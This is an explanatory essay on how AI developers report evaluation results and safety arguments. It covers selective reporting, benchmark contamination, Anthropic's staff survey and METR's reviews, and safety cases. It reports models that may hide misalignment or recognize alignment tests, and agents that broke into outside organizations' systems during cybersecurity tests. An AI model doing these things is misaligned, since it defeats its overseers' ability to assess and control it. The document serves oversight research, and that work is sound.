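*Selective reporting* means publishing results that favour a conclusion and leaving out others. It can mislead even when every published number is correct. If a developer compares its model with an equally good one on ten tests, its model will score higher on about five by chance. Publishing only those five results can make the model look consistently better.

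Chan found several examples of this in launch announcements from 2024. OpenAI's post on GPT-4o covered only six of the ten standard tests that Anthropic had used for Claude 3, and he wondered whether GPT-4o did worse than Claude 3 Opus on the other four. A company can have innocent reasons for choosing different tests, but OpenAI could have removed the doubt by reporting all ten or explaining its choice.

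A developer can also compare its new model with an old version of a rival's. Anthropic's figures for GPT-4 in the Claude 3 announcement came from OpenAI's original release a year earlier, although OpenAI had since replaced that version with GPT-4 Turbo. Chan found that GPT-4 Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus on more than half of the tests that had results for both. Anthropic did include a footnote about higher scores that Microsoft researchers had reported for GPT-4. Chan thought the mistake was small, because Claude 3 did seem slightly better in his own use. A date beside each rival's score would have shown readers that the comparison was out of date.

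Testing models in different ways can make one model's lead look larger. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU, almost two points above Claude 3 Opus. But only GPT-4o had reasoned step by step before answering. When tested the same way as the others, it scored 87.2%, a lead of 0.4 points. The caption mentioned the step-by-step reasoning but didn't make clear that only GPT-4o had used it. One remedy is for an outside group to test every model in the same way. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, does this for a coding benchmark.

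Charts can exaggerate a small gap even when the numbers on them are right. If a developer plots 86.4% and 86.8% on an axis that starts at 85%, the second bar is almost 30% taller than the first. On an axis that starts at zero, the bars would look almost the same height. Drawing the confidence intervals would also help, because they would overlap by about two thirds of their length.

A developer can avoid unfavourable comparisons by using a test that nobody else has. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes OpenAI's announcement that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on an internal test called Expert-SWE, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI gave no scores for other companies' models and didn't describe how it had built or checked the test. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the 4.6-point gain was more than luck, because even calculating the standard error requires knowing the number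 of questions.

### Publishing the best of many variants

A developer usually ends up with several candidate versions of a model. Even if they are all equally good, their test scores will differ by luck, so a developer that publishes the highest score will overstate how good its model is. With 27 equally good versions, the best score is on average about two standard errors above the long-run average they share.

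Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which people ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants there leading up to the April 2025 release of its Llama 4 models. Developers could test many versions and withhold the scores of those they didn't release. To see how much luck was involved, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

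LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that the two copies' scores were within each other's margin of error, that any developer could test variants, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It also rejected the paper's estimate of how much a developer could gain. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another, and these can't both be right. LMArena's own simulation produced a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

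A short technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, explains much of the disagreement. A variant can score highest because it is better or because it was lucky. Singh and colleagues' simulation counted both effects, while LMArena counted only luck because it considered helping a developer find its best model part of a benchmark's job. The effect of luck also shrinks as votes come in. The margins of error on the identical copies were about 20 points either way, so the standard error was about 10 points, and the top score among 27 equally good variants would have been about 20 points too high. With more votes, that figure would fall towards LMArena's. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in.

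Collecting fresh votes is a good way to correct for luck, but it doesn't reveal the unpublished scores. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that LMArena's initial reply didn't address this. If a company publishes one score and withholds 26, readers can't see how much its versions varied or how hard it worked to get the top score. Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every score permanently and limit how many variants a developer could test at a time. Several of them worked for Cohere, which also enters models on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

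Llama 4 also showed a problem that more votes could not fix. Meta's Maverick model reached second place, which puzzled users because it didn't seem that good. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, Meta may have entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed slightly from the one people could use. The score may have been accurate for that version, but it was a poor guide to the model Meta released.

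In a safety report, a developer might instead select a low score. Suppose it runs the troubleshooting test ten times, and scores vary by chance from run to run with a standard error of 3 points. The lowest of the ten will be about 4.6 points below their average. A model that averages 72 could then score about 67 on its lowest run, and a developer that published only that run would report the model as below the threshold for filters.

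### Questions the model has already seen

*Contamination* occurs when a model's training data contain a test's questions or answers, so that the model can score well by remembering them. It often happens by accident, because developers train on text from the internet, where people post test questions. It can affect human comparisons too. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, a few participants found questions from one of the tests posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on that test early.

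The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model reads a description of each problem and changes the code, and automated tests check whether the change works. OpenAI introduced this version in August 2024 after engineers had screened out faulty problems, and developers adopted it as the standard measure of coding ability. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark.

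OpenAI gave two reasons, which push scores in opposite directions. Its engineers reviewed 138 problems that the o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In some, the tests required a function name that wasn't in the description, so changes that worked were rejected. In others, the tests checked for features nobody had asked for. These faults make models look weaker than they are. The 59.4% applies only to the hard problems OpenAI chose to review. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, though the problems OpenAI didn't review may contain faults too.

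Contamination makes models look stronger than they are. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning included details it had evidently remembered from the software's release notes. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or descriptions from memory.

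The best score at the time was 80.9%. If about 16% of the problems were unfair, a model that had memorized no answers could score roughly 84% at most, so the total alone couldn't show whether the top model was coding almost perfectly or coding less well with help from memorized answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* noted that OpenAI might have a strategic interest in discrediting a test on which rivals did well. But OpenAI published examples of the models' answers beside the original fixes, and its own model was among those it found reproducing fixes from memory.

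OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July, when its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of that test's problems were also broken. By then, the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Models' other work shows that they did become much better at coding over this period, but neither test could measure by how much.

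Ganhotra proposes that every published leaderboard include a record of how people checked the test, what they removed and what they did about leaks. He also wants a second score on only the questions known to be clean. In the running example, suppose the developer finds ten of the test's 100 questions online. The model got nine of those ten right, but only 51 of the other 90, or 57%. The developer should publish both the 60% and the 57%. Ganhotra criticizes OpenAI for publishing its findings about both coding tests without listing the faulty problems, because others could have used the list to recalculate their scores. Companies have begun to mention memorization in footnotes to their results, but readers can't tell from a footnote how many points to take off.

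When a test measures a dangerous ability, contamination tends to make the model look more dangerous than it is, and faulty questions tend to make it look safer. A developer can check for contamination by writing new questions after the model's training ends and comparing its scores on the old and new ones. To find faulty questions, the developer can have experts read those that every model gets wrong.

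### Listing every test

A simple rule would prevent most selective reporting. For each claim, a developer should list every relevant test it ran on the model or on any version it considered releasing, whatever the result. The list should include tests it abandoned, with the reason. In the running example, the list might look like this.

| Test | Planned in advance? | Result (standard error) | Comparison |
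|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting, one attempt, no search | Yes, main result | 60 of 100 (4.9 points) | Twelve biologists averaged 62 |
| Same questions, several attempts and search | Yes | 80 of 100 (4.0 points) | None, because the biologists had no search tool |
| Same questions, first conditions, without ten found online | No, added after a check for leaks | 51 of 90 (5.2 points) | None |
| Same questions, first conditions, six unreleased variants | Yes | 54 to 63 of 100 | Released version scored 60 |
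| Private test of weapons knowledge | Yes | 23 of 33 (8.0 points) | None |
| Laboratory trial with novices | Yes | Stopped after two weeks because of a faulty freezer | None |

A reader should take one alarming result among three tests more seriously than one among 300, but can correct for the number of tests only if the developer reports it.

Developers run thousands of small checks during training, too many for a full list to be useful. They can leave out checks that are irrelevant to the claim and group similar runs in one row, as the table does with the six variants, provided they give the number of runs and the range of scores. If a test is too sensitive to describe, they can still list it and say why the details are missing. The row for the 80 is the most important in the table, because without it the model would appear to be below the threshold for filters.

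## Arguing from test results to a safety conclusion

A developer can list every test it ran and still leave readers unsure whether its model is safe enough to release. That decision depends on what people could do with the model, but test scores measure only how it answered questions. A *safety argument* connects the scores to the decision through a chain of stated premises and evidence leading to the conclusion that the system's risk is acceptable.

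### The argument from inability

The simplest safety argument is that the model can't do the harmful thing, whoever asks and however they ask. The developer in the running example can't argue this about its main model, which answered 80 of the 100 troubleshooting questions when given a search tool and several attempts. Suppose the developer also has a smaller model, which answered only 45 under the same conditions, and wants to release it without filters. Its argument for doing so has five premises.

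| Premise | The developer's version | What readers need in order to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The harm needs a certain ability | A novice can't make a weapon without expert help when experiments fail | The steps leading to the harm, and the other kinds of help the developer considered |
| The test would reveal the ability | A model that could give this help would score at least 70 | Sample questions, and scores for people who can give such help |
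| Elicitation was adequate | The model had search and several attempts, and staff spent four weeks on prompts | The full test conditions, the number of refusals and the reasons for wrong answers |
| The score is below a threshold fixed beforehand | 45 is below 70, which the developer chose before the test | The threshold, the date and reasons for choosing it, and the score's error bars |
| Nothing relevant will change before the next test | Better prompts and tools will add less than 25 points in six months | The date of the next test, and what would make the developer bring it forward |

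A developer needs experts who know why attempts to make weapons fail, because testing the model can't show what someone would need to cause the harm. Even these experts may overlook a route. If a novice's main difficulty were obtaining materials, a model that was bad at troubleshooting might still help a great deal.

To show that a test would reveal an ability, developers often use a *rule-out evaluation*, a test so much easier than causing the real harm that they take failure as a sign that the danger is absent. Anthropic used a set of hacking challenges this way for Claude 4. It reasoned, in a passage quoted by AI Lab Watch, that a model without these skills was unlikely to carry out attacks alone or give experts meaningful help. If the model passes, the developer needs a harder test or a different argument, because passing does little to show whether the model is dangerous, as Anthropic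 found with its quick biology tests.

Evaluators are running out of harder tests. In June, METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5 to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that every public model METR had evaluated had failed, and METR couldn't set a limit. METR still judged that the model was probably unable to "fully and reliably automate" research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this on the general trend in AI progress and a little information from Anthropic, as well as on the mistakes it saw the model make. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) ran only a few tests itself and relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee.

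It is also easy to lose track of a threshold from one report to the next. In its report on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic wrote that the model's scores on LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, were too high for the test to count as a valid rule-out evaluation. According to AI Lab Watch, the Claude 4 report didn't mention this and described the new models as below the threshold. A developer that retires a test because models have become too good at it should say so in every later report that includes the test.

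The premise that nothing will change after a test is a forecast. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the same puzzle games rose from 13% to 95% within about a month because people built better scaffolds for it. A developer that had relied on a 25-point gap would have been wrong before its next scheduled test.

Doubts about the premises add up. If a reader is 90% sure of each of the five premises, and they are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.9^5, or about 59%. To be 95% sure of all five, the reader would have to be about 99% sure of each. The conclusion can still be true if a premise is false, because the model may be harmless for a reason the developer never mentioned. But the same reasoning may then lead the developer to a wrong conclusion about its next model.

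### Reports that left the argument out

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, examined reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in 2025. He criticized the companies' elicitation, but his main complaint was that they usually didn't explain why their results implied safety. The models often seemed to perform well on tests of dangerous capabilities, especially those related to biological weapons and cyberattacks.

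One of his examples was OpenAI's report on o3. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats, which implied that they couldn't yet. It published results from four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. On one, o3 did so well that OpenAI described the test as close to saturation. On the other three, o3 matched or clearly beat human experts. OpenAI may have had a good reason to think that o3 was still below the threshold, since experts have hands-on skills that a written test can miss. But it didn't give a reason or say what score would have changed its mind.

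In another example, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and named two groups of network challenges as its key indicators of catastrophic risk. In one group, Opus 4 solved the only easy challenge and one of three medium ones, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 had solved none of the four. In the other, which used three simulated networks, Anthropic reported only that Opus 4 did generally better than Sonnet 3.7, which had already passed two of the three. Opus 4 must therefore have done well, but Anthropic concluded that it lacked dangerous abilities without giving readers its score on the simulated networks or a threshold to compare it with.

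These gaps don't show that either model was dangerous, and Stein-Perlman allowed that some of the companies' unexplained choices might be justified. He said that better elicitation costs money, but that explaining how to interpret a result "should be easy". A developer that has reached a conclusion presumably has reasons and could write them down in a few paragraphs.

Since then, the best models have become too capable in some areas for the inability argument to work. Anthropic now treats Claude Opus 5.5 as able to help make known chemical and biological weapons. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the company's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before the release of a model that reaches the lower, High threshold.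 A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it.

Companies also explain more of their reasoning. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is 186 pages long, and its section on misalignment sets out eight numbered claims and a list of limitations. Readers can now object to a particular claim, which was hard to do with the 2025 reports. Outside reviewers have begun to do this in detail, for example in METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report.

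### The survey of 16 staff

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Its main premise was that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate such work and was not very close to doing so. Anthropic used AI research as an early indicator for other fields because it was the field the company understood best.

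Most of the company's automated tests had become too easy to support this premise, so it relied mainly on the survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

Eleven people chose that answer at first and five didn't. Anthropic contacted the five and reported that they either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It summed up the survey by writing that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

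That summary was wrong about one of the five people. According to an appendix in METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, this person never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that the person "was clearly answering something different". That may be true, but it is a reason to record no answer. METR published two versions of its review in May. The original treats the miscount as a significant issue, but the updated version leaves it out because METR expected Anthropic to correct the text.

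METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence in the report inadequate to establish it. With only that evidence, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. Anthropic also sent METR some examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used it, which METR found informative but still not enough. METR agreed because of its own tests of the model and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating any dangerous field of research.

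Months of public use are good evidence about Opus 4.6, but no developer can have that evidence when it decides whether to release a model. Anthropic's conclusion turned out to be right, yet a company that used the same survey to clear a more dangerous model could have made a serious mistake.

### What the survey could support

In the end, fifteen people put the chance below 50%. They would have chosen that answer whether they thought it was 1% or 45%, but those estimates call for different decisions. In the earlier example, adding safeguards meant losing 1 unit but prevented a loss of 20 units if the model was dangerous. At a 1% chance of danger, the expected loss without safeguards is 0.2 units, so they aren't worth adding. At 45%, it is 9 units, so leaving them out would be reckless.

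The survey doesn't even show that the average estimate was below 50%. If fifteen people thought the chance was 49% and the one who didn't answer was certain that the model met the threshold, the average would be about 52%. That is unlikely, but the answers don't rule it out.

Anthropic's summary also left out a qualifier. The survey asked staff about "modest" scaffolding improvements, but the risk report omitted "modest". A reader could therefore think staff had ruled out that even a very good scaffold would make the difference.

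METR found several features of the survey that might have nudged people towards low answers. In the opening lines, Anthropic told staff that the survey was one of its main inputs on "ruling out or in" a higher risk level. The main question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Anthropic also followed up only on answers that implied more risk, so nobody would have found out if two of the eleven people who first chose "unlikely" had also misread the question and been thinking of a harder threshold. METR considered these issues minor. From the summaries it saw, it had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five.

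The small sample is also a problem, though a larger one would only partly help. If none of 16 randomly chosen employees thinks the model meets the threshold, up to about 17% of all staff might still think so. With 160 employees, the limit would be about 2%. But these figures cover only what staff believe, and they could all be wrong in the same way. METR's randomized trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity left it sceptical that people judge such effects accurately. It especially doubted that staff who hadn't spent much time with a model could judge the most it could achieve.

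In the survey, 15 of 16 staff thought, some after a follow-up, that Opus 4.6 probably couldn't replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with modest improvements. The other didn't answer the question. This is useful evidence that full replacement wasn't imminent, but it falls far short of showing that the risk was very low.

### Repairing the survey and the argument around it

METR recommended finer answer options, neutral wording, a larger sample and details of how much access respondents had to the model. The table includes these recommendations and fixes for the other faults.

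| Fault | Repair |
|---|---|
| The lowest answer was "under 50%" | Let people give any percentage, or add an option such as "under 1%" |
| Anthropic followed up only the higher-risk answers | Send everyone the same written follow-up, and publish the answers from before and after it |
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a no | Report it as missing |
| The wording suggested an expected result | Use a neutral title and ask what the model can do as well as what it can't |
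| Only 16 people answered, and readers don't know how well they knew the model | Ask more people, and state how long they had used it and with what tools |
| The forecast covered three months | Cover the whole period until the next risk report, which may be six months under Anthropic's current policy |

The developer should also decide in advance how it will use the answers. It might commit to dropping the inability argument if the median estimate is above 5%, or if any of the ten people who have used the model most puts the chance above 20%. The second condition is useful because one alarmed expert may have noticed something the others missed, and that person's estimate would barely change the median.

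The developer could then report the result like this (the figures are invented): "We asked 60 researchers who had each used the model for at least two weeks, and 57 answered. The median estimate was 2%. Four people gave 20% or more, and we include their reasons." If the developer asks the same questions about every model and records what happens, it will also learn whether its staff tend to guess too low.

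Even a perfect survey would have left two gaps in Anthropic's argument. One is that the harm may not require full automation. METR pointed out that AI could do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the research direction. This wouldn't be full automation, but it could speed up AI progress enormously and lead to the same dangers. METR was therefore uncertain whether ruling out full automation was enough to call the risk low.

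The other gap is Anthropic's assumption that automation would become dangerous in AI research before it did in any other field, such as biology or cybersecurity. METR thought this was likely, but wanted Anthropic to argue for it, for example by comparing models with human experts in each field.

The margin has since narrowed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models Anthropic had in mid-July. But it thought those models might already have crossed their *early-warning threshold*, a lower level that a developer sets to get notice before a model reaches a capability threshold.

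### Arguing from safeguards or from good conduct

Once a developer accepts that its model has a dangerous ability, it needs a different argument. It can argue that its safeguards keep people from using the ability, or that the model wouldn't use it harmfully of its own accord.

A safety argument that relies on safeguards needs evidence about attempts to get past them. If a filter has a 99% chance of stopping each dangerous request, independently of the others, someone who makes 100 requests has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. If the developer closes an account after three blocked requests, the chance falls to about 3%, unless the attacker can open more accounts. Readers therefore need to know how often the filter blocks dangerous requests and what happens after it does. They also need to know who attacked the filter and how well the developer protects the model itself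 against theft.

This evidence doesn't apply to the smaller model in the running example, which has no filters, and the smaller model's low score isn't evidence of whether filters would work on the larger one. If a developer mixes the two arguments, readers may be unable to tell which one it is relying on.

An argument from good conduct mainly addresses misalignment. The developer needs evidence of how the model behaves across many situations, including ones where it could do harm unnoticed, and evidence that it behaves the same way when it doesn't think it is being tested. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 in March 2026 and doubted that the company's alignment tests were sensitive enough, because models may recognize them as tests. METR was more confident in the report's conclusion because the model had been in public use for several weeks without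 major incidents.

The claim "we have seen no serious incidents" is only as reliable as the search for such incidents. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of the models' work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan missed a set of transcripts from models that also had internet access. Staff came across these in August while gathering files for METR, and found a fourth break-in, which an early version of Opus 4.6 had carried out in January.

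Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. It picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, had Claude review them, and found no other case as serious. This is much stronger evidence than the earlier scan gave, and readers can see this because Anthropic described both searches. The break-ins are ambiguous evidence about the models' conduct, because the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty setup had connected them to the real internet.

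### METR's review of the misalignment argument

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argues at length from its models' good conduct, but its first claim is that they are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the company's oversight without being caught. Several later claims depend on this one. Anthropic had seen no sign of severe hidden misalignment and took this as evidence that there was none. That inference is reasonable only if a misaligned model could not have hidden its misalignment. Anthropic acknowledges, as one limitation of its argument, that its models may be better at hiding than it believes.

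Anthropic concluded that the risk was "low", up from "very low" in February. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that the company attributed the change to the recent cybersecurity incidents. Raising the rating was a good sign, because it showed that evidence could change the company's assessment.

In their October review for METR, Jurkovic and colleagues said their best guess was that the rating was correct. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk.

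That last doubt is the most serious. If Anthropic's methods would usually produce a "low" rating even when the risk was high, the rating should reassure readers very little, just like a clean result from a test that misses most dangerous models. Nobody knows how often the methods would make this mistake, but a developer can get some idea by deliberately training a misaligned model and asking a team that doesn't know it is misaligned to assess the risk.

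Reassurance that comes from limited capabilities also fades with each more capable model, unless the evidence from safeguards and alignment training improves.

### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a full written safety argument. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use them. The developer in the running example could write one for its main model, which might conclude that there is less than a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that a novice will get enough help from the model to make a weapon. The developer would accept that the model can give such help, and argue separately that filters stop novices from getting it, that thieves can't steal the model and that employees can't misuse it. For each claim, it would give test results or acknowledge an assumption. It would also list events that would reopen the case, such as someone publishing a method of getting past the filters.

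A risk report can contain most of the same material as a safety case but commits the developer to less. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) called *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* a "risk report" because they were describing the level of risk as they saw it, not arguing that Anthropic had achieved a level fixed in advance. A reader who finds that the risk is above the limit stated in a safety case can say that the case has failed. With a risk report, the reader can disagree about the level, but there may be no limit for it to exceed.

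The pilot was practice for a commitment in Anthropic's policy at the time, which required the company to write an "affirmative case" for more capable models. The case had to identify the main risks from misaligned goals and explain how Anthropic had reduced them to acceptable levels. An internal team and METR reviewed the pilot, and both accepted its assessment of the risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. METR did the same in its reviews in May and October 2026. One explanation is that the conclusions were easy to reach because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. If so, reviewers won't be able to keep accepting weakly argued conclusions for much longer.

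In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce these structured safety documents before continuing any training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) on the most advanced models. The company called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because AI models behave in new and complex ways at each level of capability. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* announced that it had introduced safety cases. The company also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

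Starting this early makes sense, because a model can do harm before anyone outside the company has used it. The company's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July. But how strict a safety case is depends on who can reject it. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. All of these people belong to the company whose model is under review.

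### Can an argument be sound without being public?

In logic, an argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them, whether or not anyone publishes it. A developer could therefore have a sound argument that nobody else has read. The developer may also have good reasons to keep parts of it secret. For example, a full account of why a model can't help with a certain weapon might tell a reader how to make one.

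Reviewers can also thoroughly check an argument that is kept private. METR learned that a survey answer was missing from its correspondence with Anthropic, and the public could not have learned this from the risk report. A few well-informed reviewers who can see the evidence may catch more errors than thousands of readers who have only the summary.

However, there are good reasons to answer no if "sound" means that other people can rely on the argument. People are bad at seeing gaps in their own arguments, and the reviewers they choose may share their assumptions. Withholding evidence can also make the published part misleading. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its August report, Jurkovic and colleagues thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public version would have been too confident in the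 monitoring.

Letting more people examine the evidence matters most when it is hard to interpret. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely give its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it. Other experts might have interpreted it differently, but the redactions kept them from seeing it.

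So an argument that rests on private evidence can be sound, but outsiders can be no more confident in it than they are in the people who checked it. They can judge more of the argument themselves if the developer publishes its structure, even when some of the evidence has to be withheld. The premises, the thresholds and what would change the developer's mind are rarely dangerous to publish. Anthropic could have told the public in February that the lowest answer in its survey was "under 50%" and that one person hadn't answered, without helping a competitor or anyone trying to make a weapon.

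## Reporting progress over time so that warning signs are visible

A safety argument covers the models a developer has when it writes the argument. The next model may be slightly more capable or far more capable, and readers need to see how quickly earlier models improved to judge which is more likely.

The smaller model in the running example got 45 of the 100 troubleshooting questions right with a search tool and several attempts, far below the 70 at which the developer adds filters. Suppose it belongs to a series of small models that were all given the same test under the same conditions.

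| Model | Staff began using it | Public release | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small 1 | November 2024 | January 2025 | 30 |
| Small 2 | May 2025 | July 2025 | 33 |
| Small 3 | November 2025 | January 2026 | 36 |
| Small 4 | May 2026 | July 2026 | 45 |
| Small 5 | August 2026 | None | 58 |

Someone who knows only that Small 4 scored 45 can't tell how long the Small line will stay below 70. The first three models gained 3 points every six months, and at that pace the line would take about four years to get from 45 to 70. Small 4 gained 9 points in six months, a pace that would bring the line to 70 in about 17 months. Small 5 then gained 13 points in three months, so its successor could pass 70 within three months.

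Each score has a standard error of about 5 points, so the 9-point gain could be due to chance. A rise from 36 to 58 over two models is much less likely to be due to chance.

### What a usable series needs

The testing method has to stay the same from one model to the next. If the developer had switched to a better scaffold between Small 3 and Small 4, the scaffold might account for all 9 points. A developer that wants to improve its setup can test at least one model with both the old and the new setup, so that readers can see how much of a gain came from the change.

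METR, for example, numbers the versions of its *time horizon* measurements. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, where length is how long skilled people need for the task. According to *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*, version 1.1 added tasks but kept the method of version 1.0.

The test also has to leave room for improvement. When models score near the maximum, a reader may mistake the limit of the test for the limit of the technology. Time horizons have no maximum score, but testers still need tasks long enough to challenge the best models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded from METR's evaluations of public models that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

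A series should include unreleased models and the date staff began using each one. Without Small 5, the public would see a line that had reached 45. The date of internal use matters because a model can start helping with research, or causing accidents, months before its release. Outside reviewers should date their findings too. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that it covers 16 February to 16 March.

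Finally, the developer should publish a forecast before each test. If it had predicted 39 for Small 4 and 42 for Small 5, the actual scores would have shown that it had misjudged progress. Without a written forecast, people easily persuade themselves that they expected the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up AI progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Estimates for Anthropic are now well above that, and readers can measure the gap because Greenblatt gave numbers.

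### Early-warning thresholds

Developers need time to build protections before a model reaches a capability threshold, so they should set the early-warning threshold further below it when progress is faster.

Suppose the capability threshold is T, models gain r points a year, the developer needs L years to build its protections, and it tests every D years. A model might pass the early-warning threshold just after a test, so the developer should set that threshold no higher than T − r(L + D). In the example, T is 70, and L and D are both half a year. The early-warning threshold should therefore be 64 at the old pace of 6 points a year and 52 at 18 points a year. A developer that left it at 64 would get no warning from Small 5, even though the line would reach 70 in eight months at the faster pace.

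Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for the pace of AI progress, and Cotra (2026) summarizes the July 2026 version in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model line meets the threshold when Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. The increase must also be plausibly due to AI doing the research and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

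In its August risk report, Anthropic called this doubling a "potential early warning" and not evidence that the threat had arrived. The far more extreme threat it had in mind, as Mowshowitz quotes the report, was that AI research might speed itself up until a single year brought progress equivalent to multiplying computing power by between a thousand and ten billion.

Crossing the threshold still matters in practice because Anthropic plans to have several protections in place by then. It plans to finish ambitious research on security against the best-equipped attackers, log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for threats, assess its models' alignment systematically, and become better than its paid outside testers at finding ways past its safeguards. Mowshowitz thought the company was not close to finishing all of this. These protections may come late if Anthropic is slow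 to recognize that its models have crossed the threshold.

### Rewording a threshold

The July wording replaced an older one, quoted in the notes *Autonomy Threat Models*, that described the danger as AI that can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams. Nobody could say exactly when acceleration became dramatic, so specifying a doubling is an improvement. It also fits METR's (2026) objection that Anthropic's February argument overlooked large accelerations short of full automation.

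A reader who tries to follow the risk from February to August gets answers to two different questions. In February, Anthropic mainly argued that its best model couldn't replace its researchers, relying on a survey of 16 staff. In August, it addressed how fast its models were improving. Anthropic did devote a section of the August report to the updated threshold, so readers didn't have to compare documents to discover the change. The best remedy is to judge the same models by both versions of the threshold. If they are below the old one and near the new one, readers will know that the difference comes from the change in threshold rather than a change in the models.

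Changing an old rating can hide a trend in the same way. When Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" in August, it also changed the February rating to "low", according to Mowshowitz. The revised ratings no longer show the increase. Correcting a past judgement is honest, but the developer should keep the original beside the correction.

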